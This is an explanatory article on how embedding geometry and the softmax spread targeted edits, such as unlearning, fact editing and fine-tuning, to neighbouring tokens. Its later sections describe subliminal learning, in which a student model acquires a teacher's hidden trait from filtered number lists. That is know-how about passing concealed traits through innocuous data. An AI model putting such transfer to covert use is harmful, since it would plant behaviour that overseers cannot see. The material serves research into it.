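# How embedding geometry spreads a targeted behavior edit to related outputs

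## Words as vectors, and what a targeted edit is

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, represent each word in their vocabulary as a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The distances and directions among these vectors make up the model's embedding geometry. This geometry is useful because what a model learns about one word partly carries over to similar words. It also makes a trained model hard to correct in only one place. A developer who tries to change a single word choice, fact or habit often finds that related outputs have changed too, such as synonyms, facts about similar people and sometimes opposites.

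### From text to a prediction

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", for example, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it and predicts again. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a 12-word German title in the book breaks into 27 tokens.

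Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the book, describe the steps in between. The model looks up each token's input embedding in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block computes an adjustment from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The resulting vector at each token's position is the hidden state. Unlike the input embedding, the hidden state depends on context. For example, "bank" has the same input embedding in a sentence about a pond as in one about a loan, but different hidden states.

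After the last block the model compares the hidden state *h* with a second table, which holds one fixed unembedding vector *u* for each token. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and sums the results (a dot product). The sum is that token's score, its logit:

logit of token *v* = *h* · *u*ᵥ

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

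The numbers in both tables and in the blocks are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. Each step follows a gradient, the direction in parameter space that changes a given output fastest.

### Measuring similarity

The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

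Word counts give an example small enough to draw on paper. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the draft chapter on embeddings, list how often certain words occur near each other in Wikipedia. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. For "strawberry" the counts are 60 and 0, and for "digital" they are 5 and 1,670. Let the horizontal axis stand for "pie" and the vertical axis for "computer", and each word becomes an arrow. "Cherry" and "strawberry" both lie almost flat along the pie axis, with a cosine of about 1.00. "Cherry" and "digital" stand nearly at right angles:

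(442 × 5 + 2 × 1,670) / (442 × 1,670) ≈ 0.01

The length of the arrows doesn't affect the comparison, so it does not matter that "strawberry" has far smaller counts than "cherry". Jurafsky and Martin picked these columns by hand to make the contrast clear. Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and their entries can be negative.

### Why words with similar contexts get similar vectors

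Linguists in the 1950s proposed that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy vegetable, like spinach or chard.

Nobody programs this inference into a language model. It falls out of the softmax. Take two tokens *a* and *b*, and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other:

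p(*a* | context) / p(*b* | context) = exp((*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ) · *h*)

Suppose "difficult" and "hard" were equally likely in every context. The ratio of their probabilities would always be 1, so the difference between their unembedding vectors would have a dot product of zero with every hidden state the model computes. If the hidden states vary in all directions, that difference must itself be zero, and the two words would have the same vector. Real synonyms are never perfect substitutes, so the ratio changes from context to context and their vectors differ somewhat.

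Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turned this reasoning into a theorem with explicit error terms. Let *H* be the Hellinger distance between the contexts of two tokens, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let *D* be the squared distance between the tokens' vectors, ε the model's prediction error, and *p* the frequency of the rarer token. Then, for some constants *c* and *C*:

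√(1 − e^(−*cD*)) − √(ε/*p*) ≤ *H* ≤ √(1 − e^(−*CD*)) + √(ε/*p*)

When ε/*p* is small, the distance between the vectors tightly limits how different the contexts can be, and vice versa. When the token is rare or the model predicts badly, the error term outweighs the other terms and the theorem guarantees little. The proof also assumes unlimited text, which Wang calls an idealization. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens and a small model trained only on next-token prediction, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

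Small trained models show the same pattern. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which words for animals gather on one side of the space and words for plants on the other, because "the organism that grows roots is" and "the organism that has green leaves is" have the same continuations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest neighbors of individual tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Those of "Nissan" include Mazda, Hyundai and Toyota, and those of "police" include "cops" and "NYPD". Some neighborhoods reflect spelling more than meaning, such as that of "z", which includes "ze", "zag" and "zipper". Separately trained models develop similar neighborhoods, most reliably when they belong to the same family.

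### Why opposites land close together too

The neighbors of "East" in that GPT-2 list include "Eastern" and "Northeast". They also include "West".

Training on context makes it hard to keep opposites apart. Standard embedding models place "hot" and "cold" close together because the words appear in many otherwise identical sentences, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is cold." *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which concerns Turkish word relations, gives this example. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) found that opposites appear in more similar contexts, on average, than either synonyms or random pairs. Synonyms often differ in register or typical subject, whereas "hot" and "cold" are used in the same conversations to describe the same things.

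The contexts of opposites are still not identical. Charles and Miller proposed in 1989 that opposites can replace each other in most sentences, but when they removed an adjective from a sentence, most people did not mistake the missing word for its opposite. The rest of a sentence often shows which of the two belongs there. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) uses a linguist's definition that fits this well, that antonyms share all the relevant properties but one. By that definition, a measure that adds up all properties should rate antonyms almost as similar as synonyms. Luisto found this in several embedding models, old and new, where cosine similarities for synonym pairs and antonym pairs had much the same distribution.

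So cosine similarity is a poor detector of opposition, but a model can still encode the difference. Diera and Scherp (2026) tested three models in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the layers after the input embeddings, cosine similarity barely separated synonyms from antonyms in any of the models. Diera and Scherp also trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to sort word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, two kinds of hierarchical pair and unrelated pairs. The classifier recognized 98% of antonym pairs at its best layer in Llama, compared with 73% in GPT-2 and 68% in the smallest model.

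The vectors for "hot" and "cold" therefore differ along particular directions, even though they are similar overall. An edit that acts on everything the two words share will probably change both, while an edit confined to the directions where they differ might change only one. Diera and Scherp measured what a classifier can extract, but they did not test whether the model uses those directions to predict the next token, so we would need separate evidence that the confined edit can change one word without the other.

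### What counts as a targeted edit

A targeted edit is any change to a model that aims to alter one word, fact or behavior and nothing else. Developers have several ways to attempt one:

- Fine-tuning continues training on a small set of chosen examples, so that the outputs in them become more probable.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
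- Fact editing replaces one stored fact with another, often by rewriting parameters in a few layers.
- Unlearning trains a model to lose the material in a forget set while it keeps the material in a retain set.
- Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and leaves the parameters as they were.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, state the goal formally. Call the model before the edit *M* and after it *M′*. The edit should satisfy two conditions:

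*M′*(*x*ₑ) = *y*\*

*D*(*M′*(*x*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε for every *x* in *N*

Here *x*ₑ is the prompt whose answer should change, *y*\* is the new answer, and ε is a small tolerance. *D*, which earlier stood for the distance in Wang's theorem, now measures how far two sets of output probabilities differ. *N* is the set of prompts on which the model should behave as before. The formula does not specify which prompts belong in *N*, and much of the difficulty comes from choosing them.

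An edit might change a model's stored fact about the footballer Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* to argue that checking only the edited fact is too weak a test. The new club means that Messi plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country, so the model's answers about those facts should change too, while its answer about his birthplace should stay the same. Spread that the editor wants, such as the change of league, is propagation, and spread that the editor does not want, such as a change of birthplace, is spillover. An edit can fail in both ways at once if the model still places Messi in the French league but now says he was born in Florida.

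Edits differ in how many other facts they should change. Cohen and colleagues contrast adding a sibling for the musician Prince, which affects few other facts, with moving Rome from Italy to France, which changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city. They also want the edit about Prince to hold for his full name, "Prince Roger Nelson", and not to change who his mother is.

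Distance between vectors cannot determine which related outputs an edit should change. Messi's league and birthplace are both facts about him, and telling which should change requires knowledge of how the world works. For single words, the answer depends on the editor's purpose. Someone who suppresses a slur presumably wants its synonyms and variant spellings suppressed too, but an editor who replaces "utilize" with "use" for style has no objection to "employ".

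### Several meanings of "near"

Edits tend to spread to neighbors, but two items can be close in one space and far apart in another, so any claim about this spread has to specify the space. Two tokens are near in unembedding space when their unembedding vectors point the same way. Two prompts are near in hidden-state space when the model computes similar vectors for them at some layer. Methods for editing facts often work with key vectors, the internal vectors a layer uses to look up what it stores about a subject. These are different from the keys in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Two examples are near in gradient space when the parameter change that most raises one output also raises the other. Items that share directions or parameters in any of these ways are entangled, and some sharing is unavoidable because a layer can store more features than it has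 dimensions (superposition).

Even within one model, two tokens can have similar input vectors but dissimilar output vectors. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses a single table of token vectors for input and output, while the 8-billion-parameter version has two. Lee and colleagues computed the pairwise similarities of 20,000 tokens in each table and correlated them across the two models. The correlation with the smaller model's table was 0.87 for the larger model's output (unembedding) vectors and 0.01 for its input embeddings. The similarities in the larger model's two tables can therefore be at most loosely correlated with each other.

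Nearness of hidden states is the hardest to interpret. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reports that in models trained on simple children's stories, contexts likely to have the same next words get closely aligned vectors at the final layer, as expected from the softmax argument. In earlier layers of large models, nearness depends surprisingly strongly on wording. Rizwan and colleagues took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reuses most of the wording with a different meaning, and checked at every layer whether the sentence and its paraphrase were the closest pair. In Llama and Gemma models, the closest pair often included the distractor instead. This happened most often around the middle layers and became rarer toward the final layers, but didn't disappear.

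The same confusion occurs when someone edits a fact. Rizwan and colleagues applied an editing method called AlphaEdit and then asked about unrelated facts that should not have changed. Shared wording made the spillover worse. The model's top prediction changed 57% of the time when the question was worded like the edited prompt, and 49% of the time when it asked about the same facts in different words.

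## How changing one word's score changes its neighbors' scores

A model computes every token's score, or logit, from the same hidden state, so an edit that moves the hidden state to make "large" less likely also changes the scores of "big", "table" and almost every other token. A short calculation gives the size and direction of each change.

### The basic rule

Suppose an edit moves the hidden state by Δ*h* and leaves the unembedding vectors as they were. The logit of token *b* was *h* · *u*ᵦ, so it changes by

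*u*ᵦ · Δ*h*

The simplest way to lower the logit of token *a* is to push the hidden state away from its vector *u*ₐ by Δ*h* = −η*u*ₐ, where η (eta) sets the size of the step. The logit of token *b* then changes by −η(*u*ᵦ · *u*ₐ). The push therefore also lowers the logits of tokens whose vectors point roughly the same way as *u*ₐ, raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way, and doesn't change the logits of tokens whose vectors are at right angles to it.

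Training pushes in a slightly different direction. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of the correct token's probability (minus this logarithm is the cross-entropy loss). To make *a* less likely, a developer reverses the process and lowers

log *p*ₐ = *u*ₐ · *h* − log Σᵢ exp(*u*ᵢ · *h*)

The gradient of the first term with respect to *h* is *u*ₐ. The gradient of the second is Σ*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Call this average *m*. The step is then

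Δ*h* = −η(*u*ₐ − *m*)

and the logit of *b* changes by

−η(*u*ᵦ · *u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ · *m*)

The score of *b* falls if its vector has a larger dot product with *u*ₐ than with the average, and rises if the dot product is smaller. In a real model the step changes parameters, so the hidden state moves only roughly in this direction, and the unembedding vectors usually also shift a little. The formula describes the gradient that the output layer passes back to the rest of the model.

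### A synonym can fall or rise

A small example has a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional vectors: "large" is (1, 0), "big" is (0.8, 0.6) and "table" is (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities: 0.8 for "large" and "big", 0.6 for "big" and "table", and 0 for "large" and "table". The hidden state is (2, 1). Some models also add a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. Here, a bias of −0.2 on "big" makes the two synonyms start with equal logits of 2, while "table" has a logit of 1.

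An editor wants "large" to become less likely. The table shows the probabilities before and after each kind of push, with η = 1.

| | large | big | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Push straight away from "large" | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Gradient step | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The straight push moves the hidden state by (−1, 0). This lowers the logit of "large" by 1 and that of "big" by 0.8. The logit of "table" stays the same, but its probability nearly doubles.

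For the gradient step, the average vector *m* is (0.76, 0.41), so the hidden state moves by (−0.24, 0.41). The logit of "large" drops by 0.24 and that of "table" rises by 0.41. For "big" the two parts almost cancel:

0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ +0.05

"Big" now gains probability because a gradient step moves the hidden state away from "large" and toward the average vector. That average leans toward "big", since the model already gave it a probability of 42%. The straight push has no term that moves the hidden state toward the average.

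A gradient step can also lower a synonym's probability. With the same vectors and bias, a hidden state of (−4.5, −4.5) represents a context where "big" hardly fits. The logits of "large", "big" and "table" are −4.5, −6.5 and −4.5, and their probabilities are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The same step now lowers the logit of "big" by 0.08 and its probability from 0.063 to 0.052, and "table" gains all the probability that "large" and "big" lose. A synonym that is already likely in a context tends to gain probability that the target loses, while one that is very unlikely tends to lose probability too. An editor who checks only one kind of context could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

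Much of the literature describes only the inheritance. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives what happens when each logit can change independently. A step that lowers one token raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the runner-up gains most. The formula above gives the same result if all the unembedding vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In the first example, independent logits would give probabilities of 0.22, 0.61 and 0.17. "Big" would gain 0.18 instead of 0.02, so the overlap between the vectors prevented most of its gain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same proportional rule as part of the "squeezing effect" and adds that a badly placed downward push can spread to the model's answers on other inputs.

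*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a rephrasing seems to have inherited probability from a suppressed answer. Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about invented authors, including that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning cut the score for that answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which the softmax moves probability from the suppressed sentence to likely rephrasings. That is plausible, but the example involves whole sentences rather than single words, and the rephrasing may also have survived because the training never removed the underlying fact.

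### Why the scores cannot all move independently

An editor might hope to find a cleverer Δ*h* that lowers "large" and leaves the other two logits alone. In the example no such push exists. The vector for "big" equals 0.8 times the vector for "large" plus 0.6 times the vector for "table", so every possible change to the hidden state satisfies

change in "big" = 0.8 × change in "large" + 0.6 × change in "table"

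To lower "large" by 1 and keep "big" fixed, the editor has to raise "table" by 1.33.

With a third dimension, the three vectors could be independent and the problem would disappear. But real models have far more tokens than dimensions. For *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained one with 49,152 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. At least 45,056 of its unembedding vectors are therefore linear combinations of the rest, so the logits of the rest determine theirs. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck and proved that when the hidden state has too few dimensions for the variety of next-word distributions in a language, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, whatever its parameters.

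The bottleneck puts little limit on the probability of the most likely token. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give that token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. If the tokens' vectors lie at different points on a circle and the hidden state points at one of them, lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability from an equal share to nearly 1. An editor can therefore usually make a chosen word the most likely one, but has much less control over the probabilities of the other words.

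Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested which next-token distributions four models can produce by choosing target probabilities and searching for a prompt that would elicit them. Targets that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, or spread it almost evenly, were easier to match than those in between. The same pattern appeared in models with random, untrained parameters, so training does not cause it. Targets generated by a language model were also easier to match than random ones. The paper also cites an earlier finding that in ambiguous contexts GPT-2 often cannot give the highest probabilities to two candidates that are not synonyms.

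The limit also affects learning. At each position, training computes a desired change for every logit, tens of thousands in all, but only the part that can pass through the hidden state reaches the rest of the model. Godey and Artzi measured how much of this training signal is lost in five model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Between 95% and 99% of its size disappeared at the output layer, and the remaining part had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the original.

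What survives often points at the target's neighbors. Godey and Artzi computed the gradients for single words in the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." in GPT-2 models:

- A step toward "Wayne" also raised "Rooney", after the footballer, as well as "Bruce" and "Arkham" from the Batman comics. Variant spellings and fragments of "Wayne" received almost as much of the push as the word itself.
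- A step toward "May" raised other months, which would at least fit the sentence, but also "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem".
- A step toward "1907" raised nearby years, along with unrelated pieces such as "metry".

"Might" cannot follow "was born on", so these neighbors come from the fixed vectors and not from the context. A step that lowers the score of "May" at the same position reverses the sign of every change, so it would lower "Might" too. These calculations cover only a single step. Over many steps, other training examples can correct some of the errors, which is presumably why GPT-2 does not write "Might" in place of "May" in birth dates.

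The correction can fail when the vocabulary is very large. Godey and Artzi trained a small model with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. In principle, the model could represent this language perfectly with any number of symbols. It learned the pattern easily with small vocabularies, but with 131,072 symbols, training did not converge at any learning rate they tried.

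Reducing the overlap directly has not worked so far. Godey and Artzi added a penalty that pushed the output layer toward perpendicular directions, and training slowed. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) instead adds a second route for predictions and gradients, which the bottleneck constrains less.

### Two edits that leave the other logits alone

An editor can avoid changing the shared hidden state by changing a parameter that belongs to only one token, most simply its bias. Lowering the bias on "large" by 1 in the first example gives logits of 1, 2 and 1, and probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. "Big" and "table" both grow by 36%, so the ratio between them stays the same. Blocking a word during generation is the extreme case.

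Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, give the general rule. If the target had probability *p*ₜ and its synonym *p*ₛ, then removing the target leaves the synonym with

*p*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

With "large" gone, "big" would end at 0.42 / 0.58 ≈ 0.73. Zhai and colleagues present this as a flaw in unlearning methods that train a model to make a token less likely, because the synonym still reveals the secret. Their derivation assumes that such training leaves the differences among the other logits unchanged. That holds exactly for a bias edit, but only approximately for training that works through the hidden state. In the worked example, the gradient step changed the ratio of "big" to "table" from 2.7 to 1.9. Their proposed remedy, which does not depend on this assumption, pushes all of the model's leading candidates toward a common score so that no synonym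 ranks first.

The second edit changes only the target's unembedding vector. The logit of the target *a* changes by *h* · Δ*u*ₐ, and every other logit stays the same as long as the hidden state does. Unlike the effect of a bias, the effect of this edit depends on the context. Subtracting (0.4, 0.2) from the vector for "large" lowers its logit by 1 when the hidden state is (2, 1), but has no effect when the hidden state is (1, −2). Making the target's vector perpendicular to its neighbors' vectors is also an edit of this kind.

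In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) edited token probabilities in GPT-2, the larger GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They found a direction in unembedding space that tracks how often a model predicts each token on average. They then shifted the vectors of ten randomly chosen tokens along this direction, aiming to make each token up to 20 times more or less likely. The measured change typically missed its goal by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2 and about 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. The relative probabilities of the other tokens hardly changed.

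The theory already predicts that last result in GPT-J, because the edited vector is used only to compute one token's score. The two GPT-2 models are a harder test because they use the same embedding table for input and output. The edit therefore also changes the token's input embedding, which could disturb the hidden state wherever the token appears in the text. The disturbance was tiny in these models too, but Cho and colleagues averaged it over the vocabulary and did not look separately at each token's closest neighbors.

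With either edit, a synonym can still gain the probability that the target word loses. This is useful when the goal is to replace "utilize" with "use", but suppressing a slur this way would make its variant spellings more likely.

### Teaching a model to prefer one near-synonym

Overlapping vectors also make it harder to raise one word's score above a similar word's. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) studied ten sentence openings in which the right next word has a close rival. For "The surgeon whose patient died on the table was consumed by", the training target is "remorse" and the rival is "guilt". Other pairs are "longing" and "yearning", "terror" and "fear", and the spellings "skepticism" and "scepticism". They fine-tuned five models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on these sentences and report that the loss often falls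 steadily while the right word never scores higher than its rival.

This failure can happen because the loss at each position depends only on the probability of the correct word. If that word rises from 10% to 30% while a competing word rises from 30% to 35%, the loss falls even though the competing word is still more likely.

The vectors explain why the gap between two near-synonyms closes slowly. Call the right word *r* and its rival *s*, and suppose both vectors have length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine similarity *G*. A training step that raises *r* moves the hidden state by η(*u*ᵣ − *m*). The gap between the two logits is (*u*ᵣ − *u*ₛ) · *h*, so it changes by

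η(*u*ᵣ − *u*ₛ) · (*u*ᵣ − *m*)

The part with *u*ᵣ gives 1 − *G*. In the part with *m*, the two words themselves contribute (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₛ)(1 − *G*). The rest of the vocabulary contributes a remainder *R*, which is positive when the other likely words lie closer to *r* than to *s*. Together:

change in gap = η[(1 − *G*)(1 − *p*ᵣ + *p*ₛ) − *R*]

When the two words are about equally likely and the rest of the vocabulary favors neither, this reduces to η(1 − *G*). Each step raises both words' scores, and the gap between them grows only because their vectors differ. In one of the models, the similarity is 0.85 between "longing" and "yearning" and 0.30 between "purpose" and its rival "meaning". The formula predicts that the gap between "purpose" and "meaning" grows about 4.7 times as fast as the gap between "longing" and "yearning".

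The experiments support this prediction only weakly. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni trained all 360 million parameters of the model SmolLM and recorded the step at which each right word overtook its rival. "Longing" took 9 steps and "purpose" took 10, while "skepticism", with a similarity of 0.65, took only 2. They repeated the run with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. "Purpose" then took 49 steps, and "longing" did not overtake its rival within 50. The pairs also differ in the initial gap, the remainder *R* and the effects of training on the other nine sentences, and these differences evidently matter at least as much as 1 − *G*.

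Prakash and Dontabhaktuni state that for "longing" and "yearning", 72% of every gain is wasted on reinforcing the competitor. This figure refers to their own score for ranking words, modeled on a rule from quantum mechanics, and not to softmax probability. A word's score is the sum of the probabilities of all likely words, each multiplied by the square of its cosine similarity to the word being scored. The cosine similarity between "longing" and "yearning" is 0.85, and 0.85² is about 0.72, so every point of probability on "longing" adds about 0.72 points to the score of "yearning". If a model gave "longing" a probability of 1, "yearning" would still have a score of about 0.72, although the model would never write it.

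The same score determines which cases count as failures. With LoRA on the smallest model, three contexts failed: "longing", "relief" and "terror". The probability of "terror" had risen from 0.0002 to 0.078, and the components of the score imply that it was already well above that of "fear". "Relief" had also passed its rival, "joy". Prakash and Dontabhaktuni then set the rival's probability to zero after training and rescaled the rest. This changes the right word's probability to *p*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₜ), which should be a large increase if the rival still had much probability. The gain was at most 5% in any context, and too small to measure for "relief" and "terror". These two words were losing to many other tokens rather than to their nearest synonym.

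At a quarter of the standard LoRA learning rate, the right words did not outscore the wrong ones within ten passes over the sentences. But across a wide range of rates, all ten contexts flipped at some setting in every model tested. The overlap between near-synonyms can therefore slow a correction, but it did not block one in these small models.

### Removing one wrong token promotes the next

*Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects, inheritance and shared directions, in a working model. The researchers asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to improve Qwen3.5, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that takes both images and text. The tasks were English and Arabic handwriting, English and Arabic document pages, Arabic tables, and math questions with pictures. The agent calculated new weights directly, without gradient training. The setup blocked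 changes to the token vectors and the output layer, so every edit had to work through the hidden state.

The model often read a page well but output it in the wrong format. On document pages, it put 75% to 90% of its first-token probability on an HTML tag or a marker that opens a block of code. In five of the six tasks, suppressing a wrong token promoted the next wrong one. Hennara and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which passes the freed probability to the runner-up, and to shared embedding directions, which make tokens' scores move together.

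In the table task, the logit of the space token rose by 17 when the agent demoted about 70 markup tokens. Softmax cannot change a logit, so of these reasons, only a change in the hidden state, as in the rule *u*ᵦ · Δ*h*, can explain the rise. A rise of 17 multiplies a token's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 24 million. The edit pushed the hidden state away from the markup tokens, which happened to move it strongly toward the space token.

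The agent had more success when it set the balance among several possible first tokens to match how correct answers begin. These edits cut the character error rate on English pages from 0.67 to 0.36 on a private test set. Restricting where an edit acts also helped. On English pages, an edit applied at every position changed about 1% of the model's top choices and made the output worse, while the same edit applied only at the first token of the answer changed 0.05% of them and improved the output.

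Hennara and colleagues got the count of five tasks out of six by reading the agent's logs, with one model, one agent and two runs per task. They did not run a controlled comparison to measure how often inheritance or shared directions caused the next wrong token. The result is still a useful warning that when someone corrects a model one word at a time, the token that replaces the bad one may be no better.

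## A word left out of training can still be learned through its neighbors

Pushing the hidden state toward the vector for "eight" also raises the logit of "seven", because the two vectors point in similar directions. A model could therefore learn to write "seven" from training that never mentions it, as long as the training raises the logits of "eight", "nine" and "six". Researchers have tested this with distillation, which trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token.

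### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the training data never name that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. The experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers, train the student on the rest without that instruction, and ask it for its favorite animal. Some students name cats, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

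Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that overlapping vectors in the output layer help explain how a student model can learn a word left out of its training data. Because of the softmax bottleneck, some unrelated tokens have to share directions, so raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. They call such tokens entangled and give "owl" and "087" as an example. Instructing the teacher model to love owls raises the probability of "owl" even while it writes numbers. That also raises the probability of "087", which then appears more often in the training data. Training the student on "087" in turn raises its probability of "owl".

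Entangled numbers were found by telling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to love an animal, asking for its favorite, and looking for the number token with the highest probability. In the reverse test, the instruction "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" as the favorite animal from 1% to 90%, and the method worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the matching teacher's data. In another model, preventing the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5% reduced the success rate of the transfer from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens seem to account for only part of the effect.

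The reversed test shows that the model links 23 with cats, but the link may not come from the unembedding vectors, because a number in the prompt passes through every layer before it affects the answer. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the cosine similarity between a number's and an animal's unembedding vectors predicts the animal's score when the number is in the prompt. Over 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the average correlation was 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.11 in the 70-billion version. The fixed vectors therefore account for only a small part of this prompting effect, and less of it in the larger model. Velmurugan did not train any students, so it remains unknown whether the same is true during distillation.

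### Hiding one word from the student

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) tested the role of the vectors during training. Most of the experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open research model with 410 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Madl made a teacher by fine-tuning Pythia to raise the probability of one chosen word, such as "seven" or "owl", and stopped early enough that the teacher still wrote fluently. The student started as a fresh copy of Pythia and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities after strings of random tokens. Madl masked the chosen word by leaving it out of both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so the student's loss contained no target for that word.

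The student learned the word anyway. On neutral prompts it had not trained on, the word's probability rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 across five teachers (range 0.49 to 0.57). In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, it rose to 0.62.

The logit-change rule suggests why the student can still learn the masked word. Fine-tuning moved the teacher's hidden states by some Δ*h*, which changed the logit of each token *i* by roughly *u*ᵢ · Δ*h*. The student has to reproduce these changes for about 50,000 tokens with a hidden state of far fewer dimensions. The simplest way is to copy Δ*h*, which also changes the masked word's logit by *u* · Δ*h*.

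Two of Madl's measurements fit this account. In tests with six words, a single shift of the hidden state explained 99.5% of the variation in how much different tokens' logits rose. When Madl froze the unembedding vectors, so that only the rest of the network could change, the masked word still reached a probability of 0.54.

The tokens whose logits rose most were the masked word's neighbors in unembedding space. For "seven", they included "eight", "nine" and "six", and for "owl", they included "eagle" and other capitalizations of "owl". Across the whole vocabulary, the rise in a token's logit had a rank correlation of 0.44 with its vector's cosine similarity to the masked word's vector. A correlation of that size can't show that the neighbors cause the transfer.

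### Changing the neighbors

Madl therefore intervened in several ways, each time making a matching change to random tokens or directions as a control. The table gives the resulting probability of the masked word in Pythia-410M.

| Change | Neighbors | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the neighbors' directions from the word's vector | below 0.001 | about 0.5 |
| Mask 100 more tokens during training | 0.03 | 0.49 |
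| Keep the teacher's logits for a set of tokens only, and the original model's for the rest | 0.44 | no transfer |
| Use no teacher, and add a total probability of 0.4 to a set of tokens | 0.13 | 0.0002 or less |

The change in the first row is called orthogonalization. It subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies in the space spanned by its neighbors' vectors, leaving a remainder perpendicular to all of them. In the earlier three-word example, "large" was (1, 0) and "big" was (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 0.8 times the vector for "big" from the vector for "large" leaves (0.36, −0.48). Pushing the hidden state along the vector for "big" used to raise the logit of "large" by 0.8, but now leaves that logit unchanged.

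Orthogonalizing the masked word's vector in the trained student removed nearly all of the transfer. The student's top predictions on neutral text stayed the same, and the word could still reach a probability of 0.93 when training included it directly. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, so the transfer can survive some changes to the vector. Madl repeated the test with eight different words, and with one word in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, where the edit cut the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004.

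Madl acknowledges a weakness in this test. Orthogonalization also shortens the word's vector, whereas removing a few random directions barely shortens it because they hardly overlap with it. In the example, the length of "large" falls from 1 to 0.6. With a hidden state of (2, 1), the word's logit drops from 2 to 0.24 before any training. The edit might therefore suppress the word simply by making its logit too low to compete with other words.

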